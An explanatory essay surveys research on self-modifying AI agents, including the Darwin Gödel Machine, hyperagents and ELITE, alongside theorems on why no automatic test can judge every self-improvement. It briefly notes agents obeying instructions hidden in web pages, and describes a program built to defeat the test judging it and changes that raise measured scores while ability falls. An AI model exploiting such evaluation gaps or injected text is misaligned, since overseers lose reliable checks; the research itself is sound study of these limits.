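Alexis Hunt, replying to Aaronson, objects that developers now train models under the supervision of other models. Hunt calls this a limited kind of "external introspection".

Hunt's objection to the premise has some force, because a training process is not entirely free of self-reference when a model's judgments help shape the next model. But a model that judges another model's answers is not changing itself. Even if a model grades its own answers and learns from the grades, the rule that turns grades into new weights stays as the engineers wrote it. Yin and colleagues would call such a system a meta-learning agent, and they regard such agents as too limited.

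For this kind of training to be necessary, the grades would also need something that only a model could supply. Human raters supplied the grades for earlier chatbots, at greater cost. Hunt concedes that the strange loops in today's systems either emerged by themselves or are additions that are "clearly not necessary in principle".

### Notes and tools

An agent changes during a long task even if the weights of its model are frozen. It keeps notes, saves partial results and writes small programs to use later. A large programming project can be far too long for a context window, so the agent has to work with files stored outside the model. According to this reply, an agent that couldn't change its own memory and tools could never finish such a task, so some self-modification is necessary.

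This is partly correct. A machine for tasks of unlimited length does need to write things down and read them back, but it doesn't need to alter its rules. For example, suppose a program checks that each opening bracket in a row has a closing partner. If it has ten internal states and nothing to write on, it can't keep count once the brackets are nested more than about ten deep, and adding states only raises the limit. If it can write on a tape as long as it needs, one fixed set of rules can handle any depth.

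An agent's notes are like the tape. Its tools are a harder case, because a program that the agent writes and later runs becomes part of its scaffold. An agent that writes a script to search its files for useful lemmas has extended itself, but it can do this without being able to replace the code that calls the model, runs the scripts and stores the files. The reply is a good argument that an agent on long tasks must be able to add to itself, but not that it must be able to rewrite the code that makes those additions possible.

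### Self-improvement through a laboratory

Aaronson found no self-reference inside single agents, but it may exist at the level of a whole laboratory. AI now writes most of the code at the leading laboratories and does a growing share of their research. Some of that code trains and tests the next models, and some of it runs the agents. If we treat a laboratory's people, models and computers as one agent, that agent can read and rewrite nearly every part of itself.

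This seems right as a description of the industry in 2026, and it weakens Aaronson's evidence. The models that score highest today come from laboratories where AI already does much of the work, so they aren't examples of what people achieve without such a loop. But the order of events counts against the claim that the loop is necessary. Models had to become good at programming before they could take it over. By 2023, when people still wrote most of the laboratories' code, GPT-4 was already capable enough to alarm Hofstadter.

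A defender could reply that the early progress needed no loop but the later progress did. Whether that is true depends on what AI contributes to the work. If it mainly adds speed, people could have written the same software and got the same agent later. The reply would be stronger if the models had discovered something about training that no human researcher could have, or if the work had grown too large for people ever to do.

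The claim is also now about the laboratory that builds the agent rather than the agent itself, a shift like the one from individuals to culture in the human analogy. Engineers have long used computers to design the chips for the next generation of computers. The chip industry therefore forms a loop, but a chip works without being able to redesign itself. Likewise, a laboratory that rewrites its own tools could produce a general agent that does no rewriting itself.

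### Does an agent need a self to maintain?

A separate argument for self-reference, drawn from biology and economics, concerns agents that have to act in changing or hostile surroundings, where correct answers aren't enough. A trading program that reaches the right answer a second after its competitors loses money. Thinking takes time and energy, so an agent must decide what is worth thinking about. It can do so only if there is a self, in the practical sense of something that gains or loses by the decision, whether or not it is conscious.

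Living things constantly maintain such a self. A bacterium keeps its internal ion concentration steady while conditions outside vary, which requires a difference between inside and outside. The biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela used "autopoiesis" for the way an organism continually produces the parts that produce it. Firms have boundaries for a related reason. The economist Ronald Coase argued in 1937 that it is often cheaper to coordinate people within a company than to negotiate a contract for every task. According to the argument, an AI agent that has to adapt for months would likewise need lasting changes to its weights and some stable centre to keep those changes coherent.

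Current agents do have trouble with this boundary. An agent that reads a web page may follow instructions hidden in the text as though its user had given them. Faudemay made a similar point about Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which picked up offensive views from hostile users after its release on Twitter in 2016. He proposed that a system record the author of every statement, with itself as one of the authors, and suggested that Tay could then have attributed those views to the users instead of adopting them.

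Success at the Olympiad has little bearing on this argument, because a maths problem doesn't change while the system works on it. Go programs face an opponent, and they beat the best human players without any self to maintain, but the rules of Go never change. Robust agents may well need a firm distinction between themselves and everything else.

However, designers can supply much of that distinction from outside. They can mark which text comes from the user, restrict what the agent may do, and restore it from a backup if something corrupts it. More importantly, maintaining oneself is different from rewriting oneself. A bacterium maintains its boundary without inspecting or redesigning its genes. If adaptation does need a stable centre, a robust agent must protect some part of itself from change, whereas Yin and colleagues want an agent that can rewrite every part.

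## Do agents that can rewrite their own improvement procedure become more general?

AI systems have become quite general without rewriting themselves, but they might become more general if they could. Researchers could test this by letting one copy of a system rewrite its improvement procedure and comparing it with a copy whose procedure stays fixed. Yin and colleagues did not make this comparison for the Gödel Agent, but Zhang, Zhao and colleagues made it for hyperagents, in the most direct test so far. The systems that could rewrite their improvement procedure did much better, and what they learned about improving agents also helped in a subject they had never worked on. However, the fixed procedure was deliberately crude, and a system with one fixed step that people had adapted to the tasks did nearly as well.

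### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Hyperagents build on the Darwin Gödel Machine, which Zhang, Hu and colleagues introduced in May 2025. That system replaces the Gödel machine's proofs with tests and keeps many variants instead of only the best one, an idea taken from evolution.

The system starts with an archive containing a single coding agent. This agent is a frozen language model with two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and editing whole files. The system then repeats four steps:

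1. Choose a parent from the archive. Agents with high scores and few offspring have the best chance, but every agent has some chance.
2. Show a language model the parent's code and a record of its work on a programming task, and ask for one improvement, written up as a feature request.
3. Have the parent carry out this request on its own code, which produces a new agent.
4. Test the new agent on programming tasks, and add it to the archive if it runs and can still edit code.

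The agent can rewrite its tools and its way of working, but not the handwritten prompt in step 2 or the rules for choosing and testing agents. Its ability to improve itself can still grow, because earlier rounds produced the agent that carries out step 3.

Over 80 rounds, the share of tasks the agents solved rose from 20.0% to 50.0% on SWE-bench, a set of real problems from Python projects, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages. The agents used Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o3-mini, which are now old models, and one run on SWE-bench took about two weeks. Among other things, the agents learned to view selected lines of a file, replace a short piece of text instead of the whole file, and make several attempts at a task and have a model pick the best.

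The archive mattered because progress was uneven. The best SWE-bench agent's ancestors include two agents that scored worse than their parents, and a system that kept only improvements would have discarded both. Zhang, Hu and colleagues also ran a version in which the original agent made all the modifications. That version improved at first, but its gains soon tapered off.

Some of the gains carried over to another model and across benchmarks. When the researchers switched the model to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best agent solved 59.5% of SWE-bench tasks, compared with 19.0% for the original agent. The agent that had evolved on SWE-bench also solved 28.9% of Polyglot tasks, about twice the original agent's score. The agent that had evolved on Polyglot showed a smaller gain on SWE-bench, solving 24.5% of tasks compared with the original agent's 20.0%.

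All of this work is still in programming, where an agent uses the same skill to do its tasks and to rewrite itself. Getting better at judging research papers, by contrast, does not make an agent better at editing its code. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues designed hyperagents so that self-improvement would not depend on the two skills being the same.

### Hyperagents with and without a fixed meta agent

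A hyperagent's meta agent can edit both itself and the task agent. The designers kept the starting versions of both very simple. The task agent passes each question to a language model once and returns the reply. The meta agent receives a one-sentence instruction to modify any part of the code, along with the location of earlier test results and the number of rounds left.

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues had the system work on two tasks in the same run:

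- In paper review, the agent reads an AI research paper and predicts whether a leading conference accepted it. The score is the share of correct predictions.
- In robot reward design, the agent writes a reward function, the formula that scores a robot's behaviour while it learns. During the run, the aim was to make a simulated four-legged robot walk forward. In the final test, the agent had to write a new function that would make the robot raise its body as high as possible, for which the best method is to jump.

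They ran each method five times, for 100 rounds each, and tested the best agents on new tasks. The table gives the median scores with 95% confidence intervals. With only five runs, each interval runs from the lowest result to the highest.

| System | Can the meta agent change? | Paper review | Robot reward design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | – | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| Hyperagents | Yes | 0.710 (0.590–0.750) | 0.372 (0.355–0.436) |
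| Hyperagents, fixed meta agent | No | 0.0 (0.0–0.130) | 0.213 (0.180–0.348) |
| Hyperagents, no archive | Yes | 0.0 (0.0–0.560) | 0.116 (0.0–0.348) |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, original | All but the instruction step | 0.0 (0.0–0.510) | 0.0 (0.0–0.090) |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, adapted by hand | All but the instruction step | 0.590 (0.570–0.650) | 0.348 (0.305–0.385) |

On both tasks, the worst run with an editable meta agent beat the best run with a fixed one, so the difference is clear even though five runs are few.

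The hyperagents' success depended on both self-modification and an archive that people had designed and the agents could not change. In the version without the archive, each new agent replaced the previous one even if it was worse, and the typical run made little or no progress.

The last row of the table counts most against the claim that self-reference is necessary. For this version, the researchers rewrote the prompt in the Darwin Gödel Machine's instruction step to suit the new tasks. The agents still could not edit that step, but the median score on paper review rose from 0.0 to 0.590. Hyperagents scored higher on both tasks, but neither difference was statistically significant. The hyperagents' reward functions almost always led the robot to jump, while those from the adapted system often left it standing as tall as it could.

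A defender of self-reference can reply that the adapted system needed people to adapt it, and would need them again for the next subject, whereas hyperagents needed no such help. This advantage is real, and it is a kind of generality, because the same starting program can improve at a wider range of tasks. But where the fixed step already suited the task, making it editable brought no visible benefit. On Polyglot, hyperagents rose from 8.4% to 26.7%, about the same gain as the Darwin Gödel Machine, which rose from 14.2% to 30.7%.

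### What the scores of zero mean

The starting agent scored zero on paper review because its answers were not in the format the test required. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues state that this was an interface failure and does not mean that the model could not review papers.

Most of the rise from zero to 0.710 could come from giving answers that could be scored, because an agent that gives the same valid answer every time can be right about half the time. One version in the experiment accepted 99% of papers and judged 49% of them correctly. That would leave about 20 percentage points for better judgment. The human-designed reviewer used for comparison scored 0.630.

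The edits behind the best reviewing agent fit this account. Early on, the meta agent added error handling and told the task agent to answer with exactly "accept" or "reject". Later it added a list of common reasons for rejection, and then a procedure for finding weaknesses before deciding.

In the typical run, the fixed meta agent had 100 rounds to get the task agent to answer properly, and failed. A human programmer who looked at the test results would probably have fixed the problem within minutes. The meta agent's one-sentence instruction did not mention that the aim was a higher score. The experiment therefore shows that self-modification can rescue a very poor improver. It provides much less evidence about whether a good fixed improver would also fall behind, and the results from the system adapted by hand suggest that the gap might be small.

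Differences in computation may also explain part of the gap. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues gave every method the same number of rounds, but not the same amount of computation. A meta agent that rewrites itself can start calling the language model many more times per round, up to a time limit, and a fixed one cannot make that change. The researchers leave a comparison with equal computation for later work.

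*Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (2026) argues that it is essential to compare a scaffold that has evolved over many rounds with an ordinary agent that spends the same computation on its answers, for example by making more attempts, and to test both on new tasks. In *Hierarchical Self-Improvement*, Zhou (2026) summarises the outcome by saying that automatic scaffold evolution may fail to beat this simple alternative, and that the evolved scaffolds can be badly overfitted to the tasks that shaped them. The hyperagents experiment used new tasks for its final scores, but it did not include a comparison with an ordinary agent given the same computation.

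### The tools that hyperagents wrote for themselves

The meta agents built tools for their own work, although nobody had told them to. This makes self-modification more interesting than if it had only fixed an answer format.

One was a performance tracker, which records the score of every generation of agents in a file and compares the average of the last five scores with the average of the previous five, so the meta agent can check whether recent changes are helping.

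Another was a memory that persisted between rounds, in which the meta agent stored conclusions as well as numbers. In one run, it noted that generation 55 judged 63% of papers correctly but was too harsh, and that generation 64 was slightly less accurate but better balanced. Accuracy then fell to 52% in generation 66, which accepted 94% of the papers. The meta agent attributed this to an overcorrection in the previous generation and wrote a plan with explicit criteria for rejecting a paper.

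The meta agents also wrote a check that warns when nearly all of the task agent's answers are the same. It flagged the version that accepted 99% of papers, and accuracy rose from 49% to 63% after the meta agent corrected the bias.

A score log, a notebook and a bias check are standard engineering practices. A designer who had thought of them could have built them into a fixed meta agent, which would then have been a much stronger competitor. The result is still impressive because the system added tools that its designers had left out. It supports Yin and colleagues' point that a human design may lack something useful, but not the idea that an agent has to rewrite itself to find it.

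### Moving the improver to a new subject

A tracker and a notebook should be useful for almost any task. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues tested whether hyperagents had learned something general about improvement by moving them to a third task, grading solutions to mathematics problems at the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad. The agent reads a problem, a proposed solution and the grading guidelines, then awards 0, 1, 6 or 7 points. Its score is the share of its grades that match human experts' grades.

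They measured the skill of a meta agent with a quantity called improvement@50, or imp@50:

imp@50 = (test score of the best of up to 50 new task agents) − (test score of the starting task agent)

The meta agent stays fixed throughout this test. Otherwise, a meta agent that was weak at first but improved itself quickly would get credit for skill it did not yet have.

The researchers took one hyperagent from each of the five earlier runs, choosing ones whose descendants had improved a lot within a few generations. They transferred the whole hyperagent, only its meta agent, only its task agent, or neither, and used the original simple version of any part they left out.

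| Part transferred | Lowest and highest gain in the five runs | Median imp@50 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.00 to 0.13 | 0.000 |
| Task agent only | 0.00 to 0.56 | 0.100 |
| Meta agent only | 0.55 to 0.66 | 0.620 |
| Both | 0.54 to 0.63 | 0.630 |

Nearly all of the benefit came from the meta agent. Its experience with papers and robots had made it much better at producing agents that grade mathematics. Agents from the hand-adapted Darwin Gödel Machine had done well on papers and robots, but their median gain on mathematics was 0.0. People had adapted the instruction step to the paper and robot tasks, and the agents had learned little about improvement that they could use on other tasks.

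This is the best evidence so far that rewriting the improvement procedure can make a system more general. But the starting agent again scored zero because it gave its answers in the wrong format. The transferred meta agents came from runs in which progress had depended on fixing this problem, so part of what transferred may have been a procedure for checking the format. A test that started from a working grader would better show how much else they had learned.

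Zhang, Zhao and colleagues did one run of roughly this kind. They combined a transferred meta agent with ProofAutoGrader, a grader other researchers had designed, and ran the system for 200 rounds. The score rose from 0.670 to 0.700 on the test set and from 0.561 to 0.601 on the full benchmark. The gain is useful but far smaller than 0.630, and they did no matching run with a fixed meta agent, so we can't tell how much of it depended on self-modification.

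The transfer test also provides evidence in favour of fixed improvers. The transferred meta agents could no longer rewrite themselves, yet in 50 rounds they produced graders with a median score of 0.630. When transferred hyperagents kept rewriting themselves for 200 rounds, the median was 0.640. Once a good improver existed, further self-modification added almost nothing on this task. Schmidhuber similarly noted that the best program for a Gödel machine may be one that no longer rewrites itself.

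There is also no firm evidence that improvements build on each other from one subject to the next. Hyperagents that started afresh on mathematics grading reached 0.610 after 200 rounds, which was not significantly different from the transferred agents' 0.640, although the transferred agents improved faster. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues write that their results "do not yet establish unbounded or self-accelerating improvement".

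### Making more of the system editable

The language model, the tests and the rule for choosing parents stayed fixed in these experiments. If being able to edit more of itself makes an agent more capable, letting it edit one of these parts should help.

The researchers tried this with the rule for choosing parents. The median scores, averaged over paper review and robot reward design, were 0.428 when parents were picked at random, 0.491 when the agents started with random choice but could rewrite the rule, and 0.532 with the designers' own rule. The agents that could rewrite the rule soon replaced random choice with a well-known kind of formula that balances an agent's score against how little the system has explored its descendants. They later added more terms, which made the rules complicated and sensitive. None of the differences in score was significant, but the order was the same as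 in the main experiment, with the editable part doing better than a crude fixed part and no better than a carefully designed one.

Zhou tested an editable improvement strategy in text-based games. A single frozen model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, plays the games, rewrites the scaffold it plays with and, in one version, also rewrites the strategy that guides these rewrites. The code that rewrites the strategy stays fixed. Averaged over five games, the original scaffold made 18.9% progress towards completing them. Rewriting the scaffold with a fixed strategy raised this to 33.1%, well over half of the total gain, and making the strategy editable raised it to 41.4%. The editable strategy helped most in TextWorld, where it raised progress from 46.0% to 65.0%.

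These results came from the same tasks that had guided the rewriting, although with new random layouts. Zhou also tested three groups of puzzles from another game, BabaIsAI, on tasks that the system had never seen. There, the editable strategy made little difference:

- On the first group, it scored 0.98, compared with 1.00 for the fixed strategy.
- On the second, it scored 1.00, compared with 0.96.
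- On the third and hardest, it scored 0.36, compared with 0.34.

The first two groups left almost no room for improvement, so they provide little evidence for or against an editable strategy. The third left room, but an editable strategy brought no clear gain on unseen puzzles.

### Later systems

Researchers have since built several systems related to the Darwin Gödel Machine. They differ in what the agents can edit and how the system selects which changes to keep.

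*The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) made the evaluator editable. In its main programming experiment, an agent that reviews code evolves alongside the agent that writes it, and the reviewer's verdicts supplement the benchmark's own tests. From time to time, a new reviewer replaces the current one if it does better on a fixed set of code changes whose correct verdicts are known. With GPT-6 Astra set to low reasoning effort, the evolved programmer passed 82.1% of new tasks on the DeepSWE benchmark. A similar system with fixed evaluators passed 75.0%, and the model alone with a simple scaffold passed 68.8%. Making the evaluator editable as well helped here, though new reviewers were still selected using data that the agents could not change.

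*Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) changes the evidence that an agent sees when it rewrites itself. In most earlier systems, the agent sees a record of a single failure. If it fails a task that depends on ten parts of its scaffold, any of the ten may be at fault. If it fails a second task for the same reason, and the two tasks share only three of those parts, the fault must be in one of the three. The Mendel Gödel Machine lets an agent compare its work on two tasks in this way, or compare its attempt at a task with that of an agent from another line of descent. With a frozen Qwen model, the system's score on Polyglot rose from 50.8% to 93.3%. The agents rewrite their own code, but Liu and colleagues designed the new kinds of comparison, so the improvement over earlier systems came from people improving a part of the system that the agents don't rewrite.

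In November, *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (Ren, Rong and colleagues, 2026) introduced ELITE, which evolves coding agents without running the new agents on any tasks. In each generation, a language model proposes seven improvements to the current agent and implements each one separately. It then reads the seven programs, decides which changes would work well together, and writes a successor that combines them. Automatic checks confirm that the successor runs and can still use its tools, but nothing measures whether it has become better at programming.

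| System | What the agents can edit | How the system judges a change |
|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Their own code, except the instruction step | Scores on programming tasks |
| Hyperagents | The task agent and the meta agent | Scores on the target tasks |
| Hierarchical Self-Improvement | The scaffold and the strategy for rewriting it | Progress in games |
| Red Queen Gödel Machine | The task agents, the meta agent and the evaluators | Tests and evolving evaluators, with fixed data to check the evaluators |
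| Mendel Gödel Machine | Their own code | Scores on programming tasks |
| ELITE | Their own code | A model's reading of the code, and checks that the program works |

ELITE gets no feedback from tasks, yet it did almost as well as the Darwin Gödel Machine when Ren, Rong and colleagues compared them on 60 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a harder version of SWE-bench. Both used the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash and started from the same scaffold, which solved 60.0% of the tasks. ELITE raised this to 85.6% and the Darwin Gödel Machine to 86.7%, averaged over three runs each. The Darwin Gödel Machine had used these 60 tasks to guide its evolution, whereas ELITE had never seen them. ELITE took about 5 hours, compared with 43 for the Darwin Gödel Machine.

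The difference in generality was larger. The researchers tested the finished agents on two other programming benchmarks. The starting agent had scored 64.0% on both. The Darwin Gödel Machine's agents scored 63.3% and 62.7%, so their large gain on SWE-bench Pro did not carry over. ELITE's agents scored 73.3% and 69.3%. Zhang, Hu and colleagues had found much better transfer in 2025, but with older models that solved only about a fifth of the tasks at the start. Perhaps those models gained more from generally useful tools, such as a better file editor, and newer models have less to gain from them.

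Ren, Rong and colleagues also let ELITE test its seven candidate programs on 30 of the SWE-bench Pro tasks and keep the best one, instead of combining them. Its score rose to 91.7% on SWE-bench Pro but fell from 69.3% to 62.0% on Polyglot, one of the other two benchmarks. They ran this version only once, so the exact numbers are uncertain. The agents could edit the same code in both versions, and only the way of judging changes differed. How general a self-modifying agent becomes may therefore depend at least as much on how its designers judge its changes as on how much of itself it can rewrite.

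## What limits how far a self-referential agent can improve?

Researchers have proved that no automatic test can correctly judge every change a self-modifying agent might make. They have also proved that changes that raise an agent's score can destroy the conditions under which learning theory guarantees that it can learn. A system might also become too complex to understand itself, though this is only a conjecture. In a long robotics experiment on one system, the agent's changes kept passing their tests without bringing the robot closer to its goal.

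### Could an agent become too complex to understand itself?

Yampolskiy (2015) suggests in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* that self-improving software may not be intelligent enough to understand itself, just as a squirrel can't understand how a squirrel's brain works. The simplest program that could improve itself recursively might already be too complex for itself to understand. A program that did understand itself at first might lose that ability as it grew, because each increase in complexity could require a much larger increase in intelligence. Yampolskiy calls this the Munchausen obstacle, after the baron who claimed to have pulled himself out of a swamp by his own hair.

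Yampolskiy says only that this may be true, and gives no measure of complexity or understanding that would allow a proof.

Some of his supporting arguments look more like proofs. One is that a system needs all its memory to model itself, which leaves no room to record the result. Extra memory would not help, because the system would have to model that too. This seems to rule out an exact simulation of a system's whole memory inside that memory. But by Kleene's theorem, a program can simulate its own code for a limited time. An agent can also run a copy of itself on a second computer and count how many problems it solves, without modelling either machine.

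Yampolskiy also sketches a proof that no program can intentionally improve itself. Suppose a program cannot solve a certain problem, then rewrites its code so that it can. The rewriting was part of how it solved the problem, so it could solve the problem all along, which contradicts the assumption. The same reasoning would show that a child who can't do long division will never learn it. It goes wrong because "can solve" first means "can solve now" and later means "can solve after any amount of self-modification".

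A theorem by Mahoney, which Yampolskiy reports, is sound but limits self-improvement less than it seems to. Suppose a program rewrites itself n times with no outside input. Anyone who has the first version and the number n can reproduce the nth version by running the first, so the nth contains at most about log₂ n bits more information than the first. After a million rewrites, that is about 20 bits. But a program can gain ability without gaining much information. The rules of chess already determine perfect play, so a program can work out better moves from them while gaining almost no information. Most self-modifying agents also receive outside information, such as test results.

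Modular code is a partial answer to the conjecture. Programmers maintain large programs that none of them understands as a whole, because they can change one part without knowing how the others work. An agent could change its scaffold in the same way. Its weights are harder to change this way, as Zhang, Yuan and Zhang point out, because they are numbers rather than readable instructions. Any self-description drawn from them would be approximate, and its errors could build up over repeated self-modification. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang suggest that an agent could instead keep an explicit "self-card" of its abilities and typical failures, but they warn that such a summary leaves a lot out, so an agent that relied on it might neglect whatever was missing.

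Becoming more intelligent may or may not help an agent understand itself. People understand squirrel brains far better than squirrels do, but they still don't understand their own. Yampolskiy notes that people can read their own DNA but cannot tell how it produces their intelligence. A more capable agent would come closer to understanding itself only if its understanding grew faster than its complexity, and nobody has measured either. Its complexity need not grow with its understanding, since it could use its added ability to simplify its code.

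An improver does not have to understand what it improves. Evolution produced the human brain without understanding anything, and the Darwin Gödel Machine selects agents by their test scores. An agent that understands itself poorly will propose more bad changes, so it depends more on a reliable way to tell good changes from bad ones.

### Can a test recognise every improvement?

No automatic test can do this for all possible programs, because of a theorem that Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. The theorem covers properties of what a program does, rather than how its code is written. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no program can correctly decide, for every program, whether it has the property.

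Suppose a checker could always tell whether a program prints the number 1. To find out whether some program P ever stops, one could apply the checker to a second program that runs P with its output hidden and then prints 1. The second program prints 1 if and only if P stops. But no program can determine for every P whether it stops, so the checker cannot exist.

Being better than the current agent is also a property of what a program does, and only some programs have it. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang therefore state in Theorem A3 that improvement is undecidable in general. This is a worst-case result, so an agent may still be able to judge the changes it is likely to propose, many of which may be easy to judge.

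Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Improvement Problem*, show what one of the hard cases looks like. They consider any automatic test that compares a candidate program with the current agent and always finishes with a verdict. Ideally, the test would be sound, meaning that it never accepts a candidate that is no improvement, and complete, meaning that it never rejects one that is. In their simplest model, a program scores 1 if it outputs 1 and scores 0 otherwise, and the current agent scores 0. They then construct a candidate that runs the test on itself and does the opposite of what the verdict calls for:

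- If the test accepts the candidate, the candidate outputs 0.
- If the test rejects the candidate, the candidate outputs 1.

For any computable test of whether a new program improves on the current one, there is a program that runs the test on itself and acts contrary to the verdict. If the test accepts this program, the program performs no better than the current one, and if the test rejects it, the program is a real improvement. Kleene's recursion theorem guarantees that a program can refer to its own text in this way.

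Moser and colleagues acknowledge that this first result is close to a restatement of Rice's theorem. They then go further and prove that no search procedure can be reliable either, even if it can read the code that generates its list of proposals. Searching is easier than testing, because the procedure only has to find one improvement in the list and doesn't have to judge every proposal. A computer has checked the proofs of both theorems.

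Some obvious remedies fail. A test that uses randomness still cannot be right at least two-thirds of the time on every input. If the designers hide the test, the agent will find it harder to construct a candidate that defeats it, but such a candidate still exists. Human reviewers fall outside the theorems, which cover only automatic procedures, but that doesn't mean they judge better, since they cannot follow a program's behaviour indefinitely either.

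Either requirement is easy to meet alone, since a test that rejects everything is sound and one that accepts everything is complete. The Gödel machine's demand for proof is a more useful sound test, but Moser and colleagues show that any test of this kind must miss infinitely many real improvements.

These theorems apply equally to a fixed meta agent and to a company that tests software written by others, so they are not an argument for or against making an agent self-referential.

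### What a time limit changes

The impossibility disappears if the designers set limits in advance. Suppose each candidate may run for at most T steps, the system considers a fixed number of candidates, and generating each one also has a time limit. Moser and colleagues prove that the system can then run every candidate and pick one that scores higher than the current agent, if there is one. The trick behind the impossibility result fails here because the candidate would have to run the whole search inside itself. That takes more than T steps, so the candidate runs out of time and scores 0.

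The self-modifying agents that people have built so far work within such limits, so undecidability is not what stops them from improving.

But the guarantee covers only the score within the time limit, and that score can rise while the agent gets worse. Moser and colleagues prove this with a chain of programs. In an example with ten tasks, the first program can solve all ten but takes too long on each, so its measured score is 0. Each later program can do one more task quickly but loses the ability to do another. Its measured score is one point higher, so the change passes the test. After five rounds, the measured score has risen from 0 to 5, while the number of tasks the program can solve at all has fallen from 10 to 5. This happens without any deception. They suggest occasional tests with a much longer time limit, which would reveal the loss.

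Even with properly timed tests, designers still have to decide what counts as better and how to measure it. Yampolskiy observes that most changes involve a trade-off, and asks how to compare a program that is better at chess with one that is better at poker. He adds that nobody knows how to test for intelligence well above their own level.

### How small a gain can a benchmark show?

Even a fair test has limited precision. Suppose that an agent solves 30% of 60 tasks, and that the tasks are a random sample of the work it is meant to do. The standard error, which is roughly the typical gap between the measured score and the agent's true success rate, is:

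√(0.3 × 0.7 ÷ 60) ≈ 0.059

This is about 6 percentage points, so a one-point gain would be indistinguishable from noise. It would also be less than the 1.7 points that a single task is worth. For a one-point difference between two versions to reach two standard errors, each version would need about 16,800 tasks of its own. Testing both versions on the same tasks requires fewer, because only the tasks on which their results differ affect the comparison. If the results differ on one task in ten, about 4,000 tasks would be enough.

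Choosing the best of many versions makes the problem worse. Suppose 20 versions each have a true success rate of 30% and each takes a separate test of 60 tasks. The highest score will typically be about 41%. A system that keeps the highest scorer would record a gain of 11 points even though the true success rate had not changed.

This limit comes from cost. A larger test can detect smaller gains, but running agents on thousands of long tasks is expensive, and an agent that has already made the large improvements has mostly small ones left to find.

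### Can an agent improve its score and lose the ability to learn?

Suppose a coding agent deals with each failed test by adding a special case to its code. After a hundred such changes it passes all hundred tests, but it may do no better than before on a new one, because each change handles only the test it was written for.

*Utility-Learning Tension in Self-Modifying Agents* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2025) uses classical learning theory to study this conflict. In that theory, a learner has a family of possible rules and picks one that fits its examples. The family's capacity, or VC dimension, is the largest number of examples that its rules can label in every possible way. Rules of the form "yes if the number is at least k" have a capacity of 1. They can label any single number yes or no, but no such rule gives yes for 3 and no for 8. If a family can fit any labels on a thousand examples,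 a rule's success on those examples is no reason, by itself, to expect it to work on the next one.

The theory normally assumes that the family of rules stays fixed, but a self-modifying agent can change it. Wang, Dorchen and Jin consider all the rules that the agent could ever reach through changes its utility function favours. They prove that the agent keeps the usual guarantee of learning from enough examples, whatever their source, if and only if the family made up of all these rules has finite capacity.

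A limit on an agent's capacity has to cover all the versions it can become, taken together. For example, an agent that uses one lookup table at a time has zero capacity at any moment, because a single table cannot label the same example in two ways. But if the agent can switch to any other table, the tables together can fit anything. An earlier version of the paper limited each version of the agent separately, and the current one corrects this.

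They also prove that an agent can cross the boundary through changes that each look sensible. The agent in their model accepts a change only if it can prove that the change immediately raises its utility. If its utility includes a small bonus for capacity, and it can always find a change that adds capacity without fitting the data any worse, it will keep accepting such changes. Its capacity will then grow without limit, and it will lose the guarantee.

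The theorem assumes that the agent gets a bonus for capacity itself, which few designers would offer. Without that bonus, an agent with no cap could still cross the boundary, but the proof does not show that it would. The theorem also assumes that examples are independent and come from one unchanging source, which is not true of an agent that chooses its own tasks.

An agent that loses the guarantee may still be able to learn. Wang, Dorchen and Jin accept that large neural networks often perform far better on new examples than worst-case theory would predict. But they argue that a self-modifying agent is at greater risk than a single large network, because it can repeatedly add capacity based on the same limited evidence.

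As a safeguard, they propose that an agent accept a change only if it passes two gates:

- Validation: the error on separate test data falls by at least 2ε + τ, where ε allows for sampling error and τ is a margin that the designers choose.
- Capacity: all the new version's rules belong to a family that the designers fixed in advance, with a capacity of at most K.

With high probability, every change that passes lowers the agent's true error by at least τ, so the number of changes is limited. If an agent starts with an error of 40%, the best rule in the family has an error of 10%, and τ is one percentage point, the agent can make at most 30 changes. To improve further, it needs a larger family, and then more data to keep the guarantee.

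The gates are also very strict. The allowance for sampling error, ε, is roughly √(K/n), where K is the capacity and n is the number of test examples, ignoring a constant and a term for the confidence level. With a capacity of 100 and 10,000 examples, ε is about 10 percentage points, so a change would have to cut the error by more than 20 points to pass. Most changes that have helped real self-modifying agents would fail this test.

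The earlier version of the paper reported a small experiment in which an agent with the gates ended with a lower test loss (a measure of error) than one without them, 0.350 compared with 0.409. The current version contains no experiment.

The guarantee holds only if the agent cannot edit the gates or can edit them only in ways that preserve the cap on capacity. An agent that could rewrite every part of itself without restriction would not have this guarantee.

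### A robot that kept improving and never finished its task

In *What Stops Recursive Self-Improvement in Robotics?*, Wang Jiaming (2026) of the National University of Singapore describes an experiment in which coding agents tried to improve a simulated household robot. The main task was to put mustard and mayonnaise on the top shelf of a fridge, which takes about fifteen steps. The agents, which ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and later GPT-6 Astra, could rewrite the robot's skills and install other AI models for it to use. Each change to a skill had to pass tests, first on the recorded failure it was meant to fix and then on new scenes. People could repair the testing system but could not write any of the robot's code. The experiment ran for 123 rounds over several weeks.

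The agents did discover a way to make the robot search for objects it could not see. The condiments start out of the robot's sight, which the instructions did not mention. At first the robot picked out similar-looking objects it could see, and the agents tried to rank these better. Then people corrected the evaluator so that it reported that the target was out of view. The agents requested a model for choosing where to look, found that its planner treated the robot's starting position as an obstacle, had this repaired, and built a search skill around the model. By round 16, the robot looked around for objects that were out of view.

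Yet it failed the fridge task in all 486 attempts, although 57 changes passed their tests. It also failed all 256 attempts at a simpler task, moving an object to a cabinet. It succeeded in 14 of 230 attempts to move an object to the sink, but in nine of these successes an earlier step had failed. Typically, the robot had let go of the object somewhere else and it happened to fall into the sink.

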